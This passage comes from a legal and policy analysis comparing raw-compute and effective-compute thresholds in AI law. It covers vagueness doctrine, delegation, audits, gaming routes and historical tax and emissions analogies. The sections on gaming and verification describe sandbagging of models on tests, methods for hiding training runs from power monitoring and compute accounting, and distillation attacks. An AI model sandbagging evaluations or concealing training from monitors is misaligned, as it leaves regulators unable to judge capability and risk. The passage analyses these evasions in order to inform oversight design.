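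However, one of SB 53's main duties, publishing a transparency report on a new model, applies only when the developer releases the model. A developer could measure effective compute after training and still publish the report on time. But if the developer learned only then that the law applied, it would be too late to protect the model from theft during training.

A developer who is unsure whether the law applies can also comply anyway. If compliance costs $1 million, that is a tolerable precaution for a $25 million training run. Complying as a precaution is much less tolerable if the law could stop the developer from releasing the model, so a trigger that is hard to predict suits light duties better than heavy ones.

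### Vagueness in US law

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process lets courts strike down a law as "void for vagueness" if people have to guess what it means or officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts are strictest about criminal laws and laws that restrict speech. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it gives economic regulations more leeway, partly because businesses can study the rules and may be able to ask the agency what they mean.

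The Court also held that someone whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge the law as vague when applied to others. A developer whose model's effective compute was 50 times the threshold would therefore probably lose a vagueness case, though the developer in the example would have a better chance.

Effective compute is most vulnerable in its reliance on an imaginary model, the 2024-style one that would have matched the new model. In *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914), the Supreme Court rejected a standard that also relied on something imaginary. Kentucky's courts had read state law to punish companies that agreed on prices above a product's "real value", meaning what it would have sold for under fair competition and normal market conditions. The Court found this too uncertain because sellers would have to guess the price in a market that didn't exist.

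In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law that required judges to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and then decide whether it was risky enough. An effective-compute law would provide a number for the second step, but if it specified only "10^26 FLOP of effective compute", judges would still have to invent the baseline for measuring it.

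To avoid this, the law or a regulation would have to settle the choices listed earlier, from the baseline to the treatment of uncertainty, before training starts. The developer would then apply a published formula to a test score without having to imagine another model.

The developer still might not know its score in advance, but that doesn't make the law vague. A tax based on alcohol content isn't vague just because a brewer may not know exactly how strong a beer will be until it has fermented. The law would be even easier to defend if it penalized only developers that knew they were covered or ignored good evidence that they were. With these features, an effective-compute law would probably survive a vagueness challenge, even if companies found it inconvenient.

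### Legal certainty in EU law

EU courts require rules to be clear, precise and predictable in their effects, especially when they can harm a person or company. Two judgments from September 2025 show how this applies to a numerical threshold, the Digital Services Act's 45 million monthly users.

The online retailer Zalando argued that the threshold was legally uncertain because the European Commission had never adopted a method for counting users, although the Act allowed it to. The EU's General Court rejected this argument, according to *Zalando v Commission*, an analysis by the law firm A&L Goodbody. The court also considered it irrelevant that another EU law gives more detailed guidance on counting a similar group of users. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that the lack of a common method led to "incoherent, uneven application of the law".

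If the judgment stands, a numerical threshold can be valid in EU law without an official method of measurement. This strengthens the case for raw compute more than for effective compute. A training run has a number of operations, just as a platform has a number of users, whether or not the Commission has chosen a way to count them. But a model has no definite effective compute until someone chooses a baseline and a test.

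The second case concerned the supervision fees that large platforms pay, which must be proportionate to their user numbers. The Commission had estimated those numbers with data from two outside companies and attached its method to each platform's fee decision. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that a common method was sensible but annulled TikTok's fee decision because the method should have been set out in a delegated act. Meta won a similar case, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

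The difference matters because a delegated act gets more outside scrutiny, including a required consultation with national experts. The Commission argued that a very detailed method might need updating every year. The General Court rejected this argument, partly because the Digital Services Act already provides for delegated acts to handle changes in counting methods. The court kept the fee decision in force for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

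The ruling depends on the wording of the Digital Services Act, which requires a delegated act to set out the "detailed methodology" for the fees. If an effective-compute law had a similar requirement, the Commission would have to set the baseline, tests and curve in a delegated act, rather than in guidelines or decisions about individual models.

A company just above the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold might make a similar argument against the Commission's guidelines on counting raw compute, which are not binding. The Zalando judgment suggests that the lack of a binding counting method would not be enough to invalidate the threshold.

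### What a legislature can leave to a regulator

A scaling law written into a statute is unlikely to stay useful for long. The legislature would have to let a regulator update the details, and both EU and US law limit how much power it can delegate.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to give the Commission the power to supplement or amend only its "non-essential" elements. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of this power. In *Parliament v Council*, a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that choices that require weighing conflicting political interests are essential, so the legislature must make them.

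The General Court also called the counting method in the TikTok case "essential", meaning essential for calculating the fee. The legislature did not have to choose the method itself, since the court told the Commission to put it in a delegated act.

An EU effective-compute law should therefore state whether it is meant to track the frontier or a fixed level of capability, set the threshold and the baseline year, and name the kinds of harm it addresses. The Commission could then choose the datasets, fit the curve and replace tests that have become too easy.

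The weights given to different tests are harder to classify. In the earlier example with coding and science, changing the weights raised a model's multiplier from 2.8 to 7.2. A regulator could therefore bring a company under the law by changing the weights and leaving the official threshold as it is. The legislature could limit this power by requiring any new set of tests to give roughly the same results as the old one for a group of reference models.

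US federal law is more permissive on this point. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts rarely find that it hasn't. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld a law that told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality standards at the level needed to protect public health but didn't specify a number. The Court applied the same general test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld the way the government funds subsidies for phone and internet service.

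The wording of the delegation is a bigger risk. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, although Congress can expressly let an agency define a term. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) also requires clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political significance. An agency with authority over a threshold for "computing power" therefore could not safely switch to effective compute unless Congress explicitly allowed it.

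An agency should also keep the final say if it uses a private group's benchmark index. In *Consumers' Research*, a private company helped run the subsidy program, but the Court found that the government agency still made the decisions. Automatically adopting every update to an index like Epoch AI's would be harder to defend than adopting one frozen version after public comment.

California would need a new law in any case, and it would have to include a method for measuring effective compute or let an agency write one.

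Pistillo and colleagues are more worried about slow updates than about delegation. They point out that Congress can let an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterward. They also cite a survey that found federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline. Quick changes would make a threshold more accurate but harder for developers to plan around. One compromise would be to apply a new baseline only to training runs that start after a set date.

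### Reasonable expectations, safe harbors and rulings

Supporters of effective compute can reply that many legal standards cannot be calculated in advance. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to criminal antitrust law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a person's fate often depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree.

AI developers already face this kind of uncertainty under ordinary liability law, because they can't know in advance exactly how much care a court will expect. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a court could treat a large amount of training compute as evidence that harm was foreseeable, even if no statute sets a threshold.

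The comparison is fair, but judges have worked out what reasonable care means over generations of cases, and they have had no cases on effective compute. Courts applying a standard such as SB 1047's "could reasonably be expected" would at first rely heavily on expert witnesses.

Such a standard does protect a developer that makes an honest mistake. Suppose it forecasts from small-scale experiments that a model will have an effective compute of 6 × 10^25, but the finished model measures 1.5 × 10^26. If the forecast was reasonable, the developer did nothing wrong by training without the extra precautions. It still could not know in advance whether the law would cover the model, but it would know that a reasonable forecast protects it from a penalty.

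A safe harbor would make that protection more definite. The regulator could publish a forecasting method and promise not to penalize a developer that used it properly and got a result below the threshold. If the finished model exceeded the threshold, the developer would have a grace period to comply. That delay is reasonable for reports and tests, but securing a model late can't undo an earlier theft.

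An advance ruling, in which a regulator tells a company how the law will apply to its plans, would give more certainty. Tax authorities can take months to issue such rulings. An AI developer finishes its small-scale experiments only two to six weeks before training, so the regulator would have to work much faster. That would be difficult for the EU's small model-evaluation unit.

A regulator could avoid individual forecasts by presuming a standard multiplier for each year. If it presumed that 2026 methods were nine times as efficient as those of 2024, the developer in the example would multiply 2.4 × 10^25 by 9 and get 2.2 × 10^26. The developer would know well before training that the law applied unless it could prove that its own methods were less efficient. But the presumption would then be equivalent to a raw threshold of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with a right to contest the result, and most developers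 would never need to measure effective compute.

### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof can matter as much as the threshold when nobody has a precise measurement. Zalando claimed that only about 30 million people counted as active users of its platform, below the law's threshold of 45 million. Its site sold both its own goods and those of other sellers, and only users who saw the other sellers' information counted. Zalando couldn't separate them from the rest, so the Commission was entitled to count all of the more than 83 million users, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

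A law could treat effective compute the same way. If a developer had no records from which to estimate its multiplier, the regulator could assume a high one. This would encourage developers to keep records, which would be fairly easy for those that already run scaling experiments but harder for a small company that had never needed a baseline model.

The developer has the model, the data and the training records, so it makes sense for the developer to produce the evidence. It is harder to decide who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. Pistillo and colleagues note that proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder than proving that it has one. A developer that had to show its model was not very capable might never fully succeed.

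The EU AI Act puts the burden of proof on the provider above 10^25 FLOP and on the Commission below it. An effective-compute law with no raw threshold would have no obvious place to divide that burden. If developers always had to prove they were below the threshold, even a small company might need to pay for a measurement. If the regulator always had to prove that a model was above it, the regulator would need access to many models to find out which ones the law covered.

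The safest rule for penalties is probably to make the regulator show that the developer knew, or should have known, that the law covered its model. A developer might then have to start complying after a borderline measurement, but it would not face a fine for having guessed wrong.

### Equal models with unequal duties

The main argument against a raw threshold in this debate is that it can be unfair even when it is clear. Suppose two companies build equally capable models, one with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the other with 4 × 10^25. California's threshold covers only the first model, although both could do the same harm. A threshold based on effective compute would treat them alike.

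Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper from CERRE, a European think tank. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project. The paper describes three meanings of technological neutrality: treating technologies that do the same job alike, writing laws that last as technology changes, and not steering innovation in a particular direction. It concludes that the AI Act's FLOP thresholds depart from technological neutrality.

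In 2002, the EU adopted a definition of communications services that looked neutral but left out many internet calling services that did the same job as traditional phone companies. Some duties therefore applied only to the phone companies, which caused complaints until legislators changed the definition. A FLOP threshold could cause similar complaints if efficient developers escape duties that their less efficient competitors have to meet.

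Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer, made the same criticism to Pinsent Masons' news service, calling technological neutrality the "gold standard" for European technology laws. The Commission's AI Office, which acknowledged that training compute was an "imperfect proxy", was looking for other measures that would be fairly easy to use.

Meyers and colleagues accept that neutrality has limits. A law may use a technical measure that is a reasonable proxy for risk, and a specific rule can be easier to administer, harder to game and easier for small firms to apply than a general one. These are reasons to prefer a raw count of training compute as a first filter, even if it sometimes treats equal models differently.

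Effective compute isn't fully neutral either. It doesn't depend on how a developer reached a given test result, which makes it fairer to different training methods. But the choice of tests can favor one kind of model over another, and a baseline tied to one year's methods may not stay useful for long.

Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a more neutral threshold, which they consider easier to measure and much harder to game. But in the Zalando case, the company's user count and the Commission's differed by a factor of almost three. User numbers also can't trigger precautions during training, because the developer hasn't released the model yet.

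Some expect the FLOP threshold to matter less as the AI Office learns to judge models directly, because few companies build models that could pose systemic risk. Direct assessment could work well for large developers that already talk to the office regularly. A new company would have more trouble predicting how officials would judge a model it had not yet built, so it may find a slightly unfair compute threshold more useful than a fairer assessment made after it has spent the money on training.

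## How each measure can be checked and gamed

A developer near a threshold has a reason to report a low figure, so a regulator needs a way to check it. Raw compute can be checked against records outside the company, such as electricity bills and cloud invoices. Fewer such records exist for effective compute, because it depends on test results and a constructed baseline.

### Checking a reported FLOP count

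A regulator can start by comparing the developer's two estimates, one based on parameters and data and the other on chips and time. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. That threshold seems generous, since honest estimates usually agree within a factor of two. A regulator could reasonably ask for an explanation at threefold.

This comparison is better at catching mistakes than fraud. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP but reports to the regulator only 40% of the data and chip time it used. Both estimates then agree at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a company's own figures cannot expose a consistent lie.

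Energy use provides another check on reported compute. At 40% of peak speed, Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 27 million chip-hours. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run would have taken about 37 gigawatt-hours. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the same run would have to explain why it used about four times as much electricity as expected. But a data center's electricity bill also covers other work, and the EU AI Act lets developers estimate a model's energy consumption.

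If the developer rented its chips, the cloud provider has its own records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit that uses allocation logs, billing records and usage data to calculate how many operations each customer could have performed. This total is only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for experiments or to serve its own users. To file a false report consistent with these records, the developer would also need the cloud provider's help or a believable account of what else the chips were doing.

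This check is much weaker when the developer is also the cloud provider. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centers. The EU also has a jurisdiction problem, since about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for records to prove compliance.

Employees may be the best check on a company that controls all its own records. Many people know roughly how large a major training run was, and a false report would depend on all of them keeping quiet.

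### Finding undeclared training runs

A regulator could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, as banks identify customers to prevent money laundering. It could also map large computing clusters using company announcements, chip sales and satellite images.

A map of chip ownership shows who could train a large model, but it is of little use for checking the biggest owners. Erben and colleagues mention Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 20 hours.

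*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a stricter method called compute accounting. An inspector estimates all the work a cluster has done and checks how much of it was for uses the owner declared. If little is unaccounted for, the owner cannot have trained a large undeclared model there.

On a cluster of 350,000 H100s, however, 1% of a year's computation is about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. An owner that accounted for the other 99% could still have trained four undeclared models at the EU threshold, but none at California's. Compute accounting therefore works better with a high threshold than a low one.

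The EU count excludes recomputation, so an honest developer's declared total can be well below the number of operations its chips performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 operations. A dishonest developer could pass off work on another model as recomputation. An inspector can limit how much work is hidden this way, because repeating the whole forward pass once adds only a third to the total.

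An inspector may also be able to detect training from outside the building. Chips training a large model together alternate between heavy computation and lighter communication about once a second, so their power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter outside the operator's control. The meter detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

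They also tested eight ways to hide a run. The most effective one concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, models trained this way also needed 93% to 267% more compute to learn as much. These results are promising, but the power readings came from a computer model instead of a real data center. The meter also doesn't count operations, so it could show an inspector where to look but not whether a run had passed 10^25 FLOP.

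In the longer term, chips could produce digitally signed records of their own work, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes. These records would make consistent false reports much harder to produce. Erben and colleagues say that the technology for a comprehensive system isn't available yet, and that it would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

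### What an audit of effective compute needs

An auditor can check a FLOP count from records, without running the model. To check effective compute, the auditor has to test the model and compare the result with a baseline.

| What the auditor needs | Raw compute | Effective compute | Is it usually secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used and running time | Yes | Only for the multiplier | Partly, but a cloud provider may know |
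| Number of parameters and tokens | For the second estimate | Only for the multiplier | Often |
| Baseline code, data and results | No | Yes | Yes, if the baseline is the company's own model |
| Test questions | No | Yes | They should be secret from the developer |
| Access to the finished model | No | Yes | The parameters are, but customers can use many models |
| Tools, prompts and settings that bring out the model's best performance | No | Yes | Often |

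The baseline is the easiest of these secrets to avoid, because a regulator could train its own baseline models on public data and publish the curve. Access to the new model is harder to arrange. To measure its loss, an auditor needs the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, which developers have good reason to protect because a rival could use them for distillation.

Trade secrets do not prevent an audit in the EU. The European Commission can request information and evaluate models, and it must keep trade secrets confidential. In its guidelines, the Commission also strongly advises companies that contest a model's classification to describe the architecture, data and training techniques and provide actual or forecast test results, so some companies may hand over much of this material anyway. But outside researchers could not repeat the calculation, and a company that disputed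 the result in court might have to reveal secrets to prove its case.

If developers know the test questions, they can train a model to do well or badly on them. If the regulator keeps the questions secret, developers can't measure exactly how close their models are to the threshold. The regulator could publish similar practice questions to give developers a reasonable estimate.

### Ways to stay below a raw threshold

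Many ways to reduce a FLOP count are legal and have ordinary commercial uses. No regulator seems to have publicly shown that a developer used one to avoid a threshold, so the routes below are possibilities unless the text describes a specific case.

**Distillation.** Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, present data in which the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They advise regulators to allow for savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model. That allowance would be a crude efficiency multiplier for one technique and would overstate the savings for many models.

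In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Distillation of this kind could also keep a FLOP count low.

Counting the compute the teacher uses to generate its answers would barely change the total in a case like this. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens and the teacher had a trillion active parameters, generating all 16 million would take about 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold. The student benefits from the teacher's much larger training run, which the EU count leaves out.

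Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, considers a company that trains a teacher model above 10^25 FLOP, never sells it in the EU, and instead sells a student model trained with less compute. Harned notes that this may not work, because the EU can also classify a model by its capabilities. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may cover models a company never releases. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A teacher used to make a commercial student might fit that description, at least if the company used the teacher in the EU.

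**Reusing a base model.** A company that builds on someone else's model can normally avoid becoming the provider of the result by adding less than a third of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested a lower cutoff for Biden's executive order, under which fine-tuning would have counted once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They calculated that 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, enough to distinguish a real improvement from ordinary variation. That calculation concerns general ability, but fine-tuning aimed at one skill can have a large effect with much less compute. The model in the earlier example improved greatly at math with only 2% more.

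**Splitting the work between companies.** Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and two others in turn each add 30%. Training the final model took about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but each modification is below the one-third cutoff. The Commission's guidelines make this hard to arrange deliberately. If one company develops a model on another's behalf, the company that puts the model on the market is the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. The companies that could use this gap are therefore mostly those that are truly independent of each other, and they have less reason to cooperate in avoiding the law.

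A company could also spread a training run over many sites, which could help hide the run but wouldn't reduce the total compute counted under the law. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found in simulations that this is feasible but more expensive than using one large data center. Rahman recommends countermeasures including tracking chips, examining company accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. The risk is greatest for rules that depend on finding large clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold works only if both advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous.

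**Favorable accounting.** A developer can lower its compute total through choices the EU's counting rules allow. Suppose training takes 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and generating private synthetic data takes another 2 × 10^24, which puts the total above the threshold. If the developer publishes the data, the Commission's guidelines let it leave out the compute used to generate the data, and the total falls to 8.5 × 10^24. A developer might also describe some of its work as failed experiments, which don't count either. These choices matter most for models already close to the threshold.

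A developer can stay under a training compute threshold by training a smaller model and letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, within certain limits, using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of inference compute can replace about 99% of the training compute. This makes every answer much more expensive, so it suits a few valuable tasks better than a popular chatbot.

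### Ways to stay below an effective-compute threshold

If the tests are good, a developer can't avoid an effective-compute threshold by distilling or reusing models, because a model's performance counts regardless of how it was achieved. The developer would instead try to make its model look less capable or the baseline look better.

A developer can lower a new model's effective compute by choosing an unusually good baseline, which needs less compute to match the new model. As calculated earlier, switching from the 2020 advice on model size and data to the 2022 advice made training 3.7 times as efficient. If a law allowed either for the baseline, a developer could cut a model's effective compute from 2 × 10^26 to 5.4 × 10^25 by choosing the 2022 advice. This manipulation would be hard to punish, because tuning a baseline well is also good scientific practice.

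Developers could also game effective compute through the choice of tests. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After adjusting for compute, release period and developer, they compared how efficiently the models turned compute into test scores. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a set of hard math problems, it was 186 times as efficient. They suspect that some developers had focused on math. Such a developer would benefit from a test with little math, because its models would be assigned less effective compute.

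A developer can also test a model without trying hard enough to bring out its full ability. In the earlier example, having a second model pick the best of 100 answers improved results as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold. A developer that left this technique out of the official test would understate the system's effective compute on those problems by a factor of more than 26. Erben and colleagues warn that developers can train or prompt models to perform badly on tests, which is called sandbagging, and that the model a regulator tests may not match the one customers use.

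Companies want to advertise high scores, which limits sandbagging to some extent. A regulator could compare a model's official result with its public ones and test the version that customers use. These checks would work less well for dangerous abilities that companies don't advertise, or for models they haven't released.

If the law fixes the baseline and the tests, developers lose most of their room to choose favorable ones, but weak elicitation can still understate a model's capabilities. A developer might be able to understate effective compute by a factor of four just by skipping an elicitation technique and saying it wasn't confident the technique would help, whereas understating raw compute by that much would usually require falsifying records.

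### What a developer gives up by using less compute

The main reason to think raw compute is hard to game, as Erben and colleagues argue, is that a developer who trains with less compute gets a less capable model. This is correct if the training method stays the same. Under the scaling law used earlier, halving a model's compute raises its reducible loss by about 11%.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute, which suggests that a company that wants the best model would find it hard to stay far below its rivals' compute. However, their data end before the release of GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

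The argument is much weaker below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold during the period they studied, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. A developer that only wants to match an older model's measured ability can therefore use far less compute.

Staying below a threshold then mostly delays a developer. At the three- to tenfold yearly gains discussed earlier, a developer that never exceeds 10^26 FLOP can match today's 10^27 FLOP models in one to two years. That delay is a serious disadvantage for a company selling a frontier model, but it may matter little to someone who wants one particular dangerous ability. Distillation can shorten the delay, because another company has already done the larger training run.

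Raw compute is therefore hard to game in a law meant to cover only the most advanced models. But if the law is meant to cover every model with a given ability, developers will get below the threshold without gaming it, because ordinary progress reduces the compute needed to reach that ability.

### Models that perform too well for their reported compute

Erben and colleagues suggest using a model's performance to check its reported compute. The regulator would estimate from the model's test scores how much compute it probably took to train, and investigate when the reported figure was much lower. This could help the regulator find false reports and undeclared models.

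The regulator would in effect be estimating the model's efficiency multiplier. A very high multiplier could mean that the developer lied, but the developer could also have used better methods or distilled a stronger model.

Real differences in efficiency between models would cause many false alarms. Suppose efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the 41-fold spread Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, and the regulator sets its limit to investigate 10% of honestly reported models. It would then catch about 30% of models whose developers reported a third of the true compute, and about 60% of those whose developers reported a tenth.

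The check may work better for frontier models. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a tenfold understatement would probably stand out. But no version of the check could show whether a model was slightly above or below a threshold. The check would also become less reliable if many developers underreported, because the regulator would be using their false figures to decide what was normal.

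A false alarm would still be worth the regulator's time. If the developer reported honestly, the regulator would have found a model that is unusually capable for its compute, the kind a raw threshold is most likely to miss. In the EU, the Commission could then consider whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. The regulator also wouldn't need to defend an exact multiplier in court, since it would use the estimate only to choose which models to examine more closely.

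## Input and performance measures in vehicle and emissions rules

Regulators of cars, power plants and computer exports have also had to choose between counting an input and measuring performance. Their rules are useful comparisons because companies had decades to adapt to them and researchers could study the results.

### Britain's horsepower tax

From 1921, British car owners paid £1 a year for each horsepower of their engine, but the government didn't measure the power. It used a formula that the Royal Automobile Club, a motorists' organization, had devised in 1906:

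rated horsepower = D² × N / 2.5

D is the bore (the diameter of a cylinder, in inches) and N is the number of cylinders. An engine's real power also depends on the pressure in the cylinders, the speed of the pistons and the energy lost to friction. The club assumed a typical value for each of these and combined them into the constant 2.5. The formula's result therefore depended only on the area of the pistons and would not change if engines became more efficient.

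At first the rating was quite accurate. The Ford Model T had four cylinders with a bore of 3.75 inches, which gave it a rating of 22.5 horsepower. Simanaitis (2013) puts its measured power at 20 to 22 horsepower.

But the formula left out the stroke, the distance a piston travels. A designer could make the cylinders narrower and the stroke longer, which kept the engine's capacity (the total volume the pistons sweep) the same but lowered the tax. If r is the ratio of stroke to bore, then for a given capacity and number of cylinders,

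rated horsepower ∝ r^(−2/3)

Anders Clausager, a motor-industry archivist, reports in the Society of Automotive Historians' *Automotive History Review* (2015) that the average stroke-to-bore ratio in British cars was 1.12 in 1907. It rose to 1.37 by 1911, soon after Britain introduced an earlier version of the tax with broad bands, and to 1.52 by 1924. By the formula above, the full increase cut the rating of an engine of a given capacity by about 18%.

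German designers had less reason to do this in the late 1930s, because Germany had abolished its annual car tax. The 1938 Opel Olympia had a 1.5-liter engine with a bore slightly larger than its stroke. Britain rated it at 16 horsepower and most British 1.5-liter cars at 12, so an Opel owner there paid a third more tax for an engine of the same size.

The British design's narrow cylinders left less room for valves, and its long-stroke pistons had to move faster at a given engine speed, which wore them out sooner. Historians disagree about how much to blame the tax for this design. Roy Church pointed out that French and German engines were similar even though, he believed, those countries had no vehicle tax. Clausager replies that both countries taxed engine capacity in the 1920s, and also credits the British tax with helping to make Britain the world's largest producer of small cars.

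The horsepower rating also drifted from actual power. By 1936, a Ford V8 that produced 60 horsepower was rated at 22, so the formula understated its power by a factor of about 2.7. That gap took roughly 30 years to develop. If training efficiency triples each year, a FLOP threshold drifts from effective compute by the same factor in about 11 months.

As early as May 1912, Boult (1912) objected in *The R.A.C. Rating* that the formula ignored pressure, engine speed and stroke, and wrote that it was fairly accurate only for strokes between 90 and 110 millimeters. The government kept the formula for another 35 years and changed only the rate, to 15 shillings (£0.75) per horsepower in 1935 and 25 shillings (£1.25) in 1940, which changed the size of the distortion but could not remove it.

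The government replaced the formula with a tax on engine capacity for new cars from January 1947, and a year later switched to a flat £10 for every new car. Neither tax was based on measured power. Hugh Dalton, the finance minister, wanted to "divorce taxation from design", partly because manufacturers hoped to export cars with larger engines. Motor Sport's *A taxation anomaly which survived the budget* complained that owners of older cars still had to pay by the old rating. According to *A Review Contemporary British Passenger Car Engines*, designers had seen the formula as a "millstone" and soon moved back toward cylinders about as wide as the piston's stroke.

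A raw FLOP threshold, like the horsepower formula, is easy to calculate but leaves out efficiency. British designers made engines worse in some respects to save tax, whereas an AI developer that finds a more efficient training method would want to use it even without a threshold. The threshold is therefore less likely to distort how developers train models, but it will go out of date much faster.

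### Emissions per unit of fuel or electricity

US limits on air pollution from power plants traditionally depended on how much fuel a plant burned. A limit on nitrogen oxides, for example, might be 0.15 pounds per million British thermal units of heat in the fuel. An output-based limit instead sets the pounds allowed per megawatt-hour of electricity.

*Output-Based Regulations* (2014), a handbook from the US Environmental Protection Agency, compares two plants that generate the same amount of electricity. The last row of the table follows from the annual totals.

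| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides per million Btu of fuel | 0.09 lb | 0.12 lb |
| Share of the fuel's energy turned into electricity | 34% | 53% |
| Fuel burned per year | 21.0 trillion Btu | 13.7 trillion Btu |
| Nitrogen oxides per year | 945 tons | 822 tons |
| Nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour | 0.90 lb | 0.78 lb |

A limit of 0.10 pounds per million Btu would allow Plant 1 and prohibit Plant 2, although Plant 2 pollutes less. The fuel-based measure ranks them wrongly because it does not account for efficiency, just as a raw FLOP count can rank an old model above a more capable new one.

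Early regulators based emissions limits on fuel use partly because they had better data on it. The choice then became harder to change, because compliance tests recorded fuel use while power companies generally didn't have to report their output. When Congress created a trading program for sulfur dioxide in 1990, regulators also allocated pollution allowances by past fuel use, which gave inefficient plants a larger share.

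EPA's *Revision of Standards of Performance for Nitrogen Oxide Emissions* (1998) set a limit of 1.6 pounds per megawatt-hour for newly built utility boilers, whatever fuel they burned. To choose that number, the agency had to convert a fuel-based limit of 0.15 pounds per million Btu into an output-based one. It first assumed that a modern plant needs 9,000 Btu to generate a kilowatt-hour, which gives 1.35 pounds per megawatt-hour. Companies replied that 10,000 to 11,000 Btu was more realistic. The agency then collected data from more plants and based the final limit on measured output. That limit implies about 10,700 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

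The argument over efficiency therefore changed the limit by about 19%. The choice of baseline can change an estimate of effective compute by far more, as the Llama example showed.

Even electricity output was hard to define, because a plant uses some of its own power to run pumps, fans and pollution controls. EPA had to choose between gross output and net output, the amount that leaves the plant. Net output gives a better incentive to save energy, but EPA chose gross output because a single meter on the electricity leaving a site couldn't separate the power generated by boilers the rule covered from the power generated by those it didn't.

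Some plants also sell steam, so the agency had to decide how much electricity a unit of steam should count as. It gave credit for half of the steam's heat. Operators objected that the agency had taken this figure from an unrelated law. The agency replied that a credit close to 100% could overstate a plant's output, and that capping the credit would be too complicated to monitor. This resembles the choice of how much weight to give coding and science in a test of AI models, although heat and electricity can at least both be measured in units of energy.

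The agency did not apply the new measure to older boilers that came under the rule because their owners had modified or rebuilt them. Those boilers kept a limit of 0.15 pounds per million Btu of fuel. The new limit was fairly cheap to check because plants already had to monitor their emissions continuously under the acid rain program. Plants had to meet the limit as an average over 30 days of normal operation, rather than in a single day's test.

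Many federal and state programs have since adopted output-based rules, which suggests that regulators find them workable. These rules limit something harmful (pollution) per unit of something useful (electricity), so they reward efficient plants. That is the main environmental argument for them, but it doesn't apply to AI, because the capability that makes a model useful can also make it dangerous. If two developers used the same raw compute, an effective-compute threshold would therefore place more duties on the more efficient one.

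The incentives to report honestly also differ. A power company wants to generate a lot of electricity for the fuel it burns, and its customers' bills record how much it sold. An AI developer near an effective-compute threshold wants customers to think its model is very capable and the regulator to think it is less capable.

### Fuel-economy targets that depend on size

Until 2011, the US fuel-economy standard for cars was 27.5 miles per gallon for every manufacturer. The standard now depends on a car's footprint, the area of the rectangle between its four tires, and larger cars have easier targets. China, Europe and Japan have also adjusted their targets for the size or weight of a car. Without these adjustments, a company that makes large cars would have to make much bigger and more expensive improvements than one that makes small cars.

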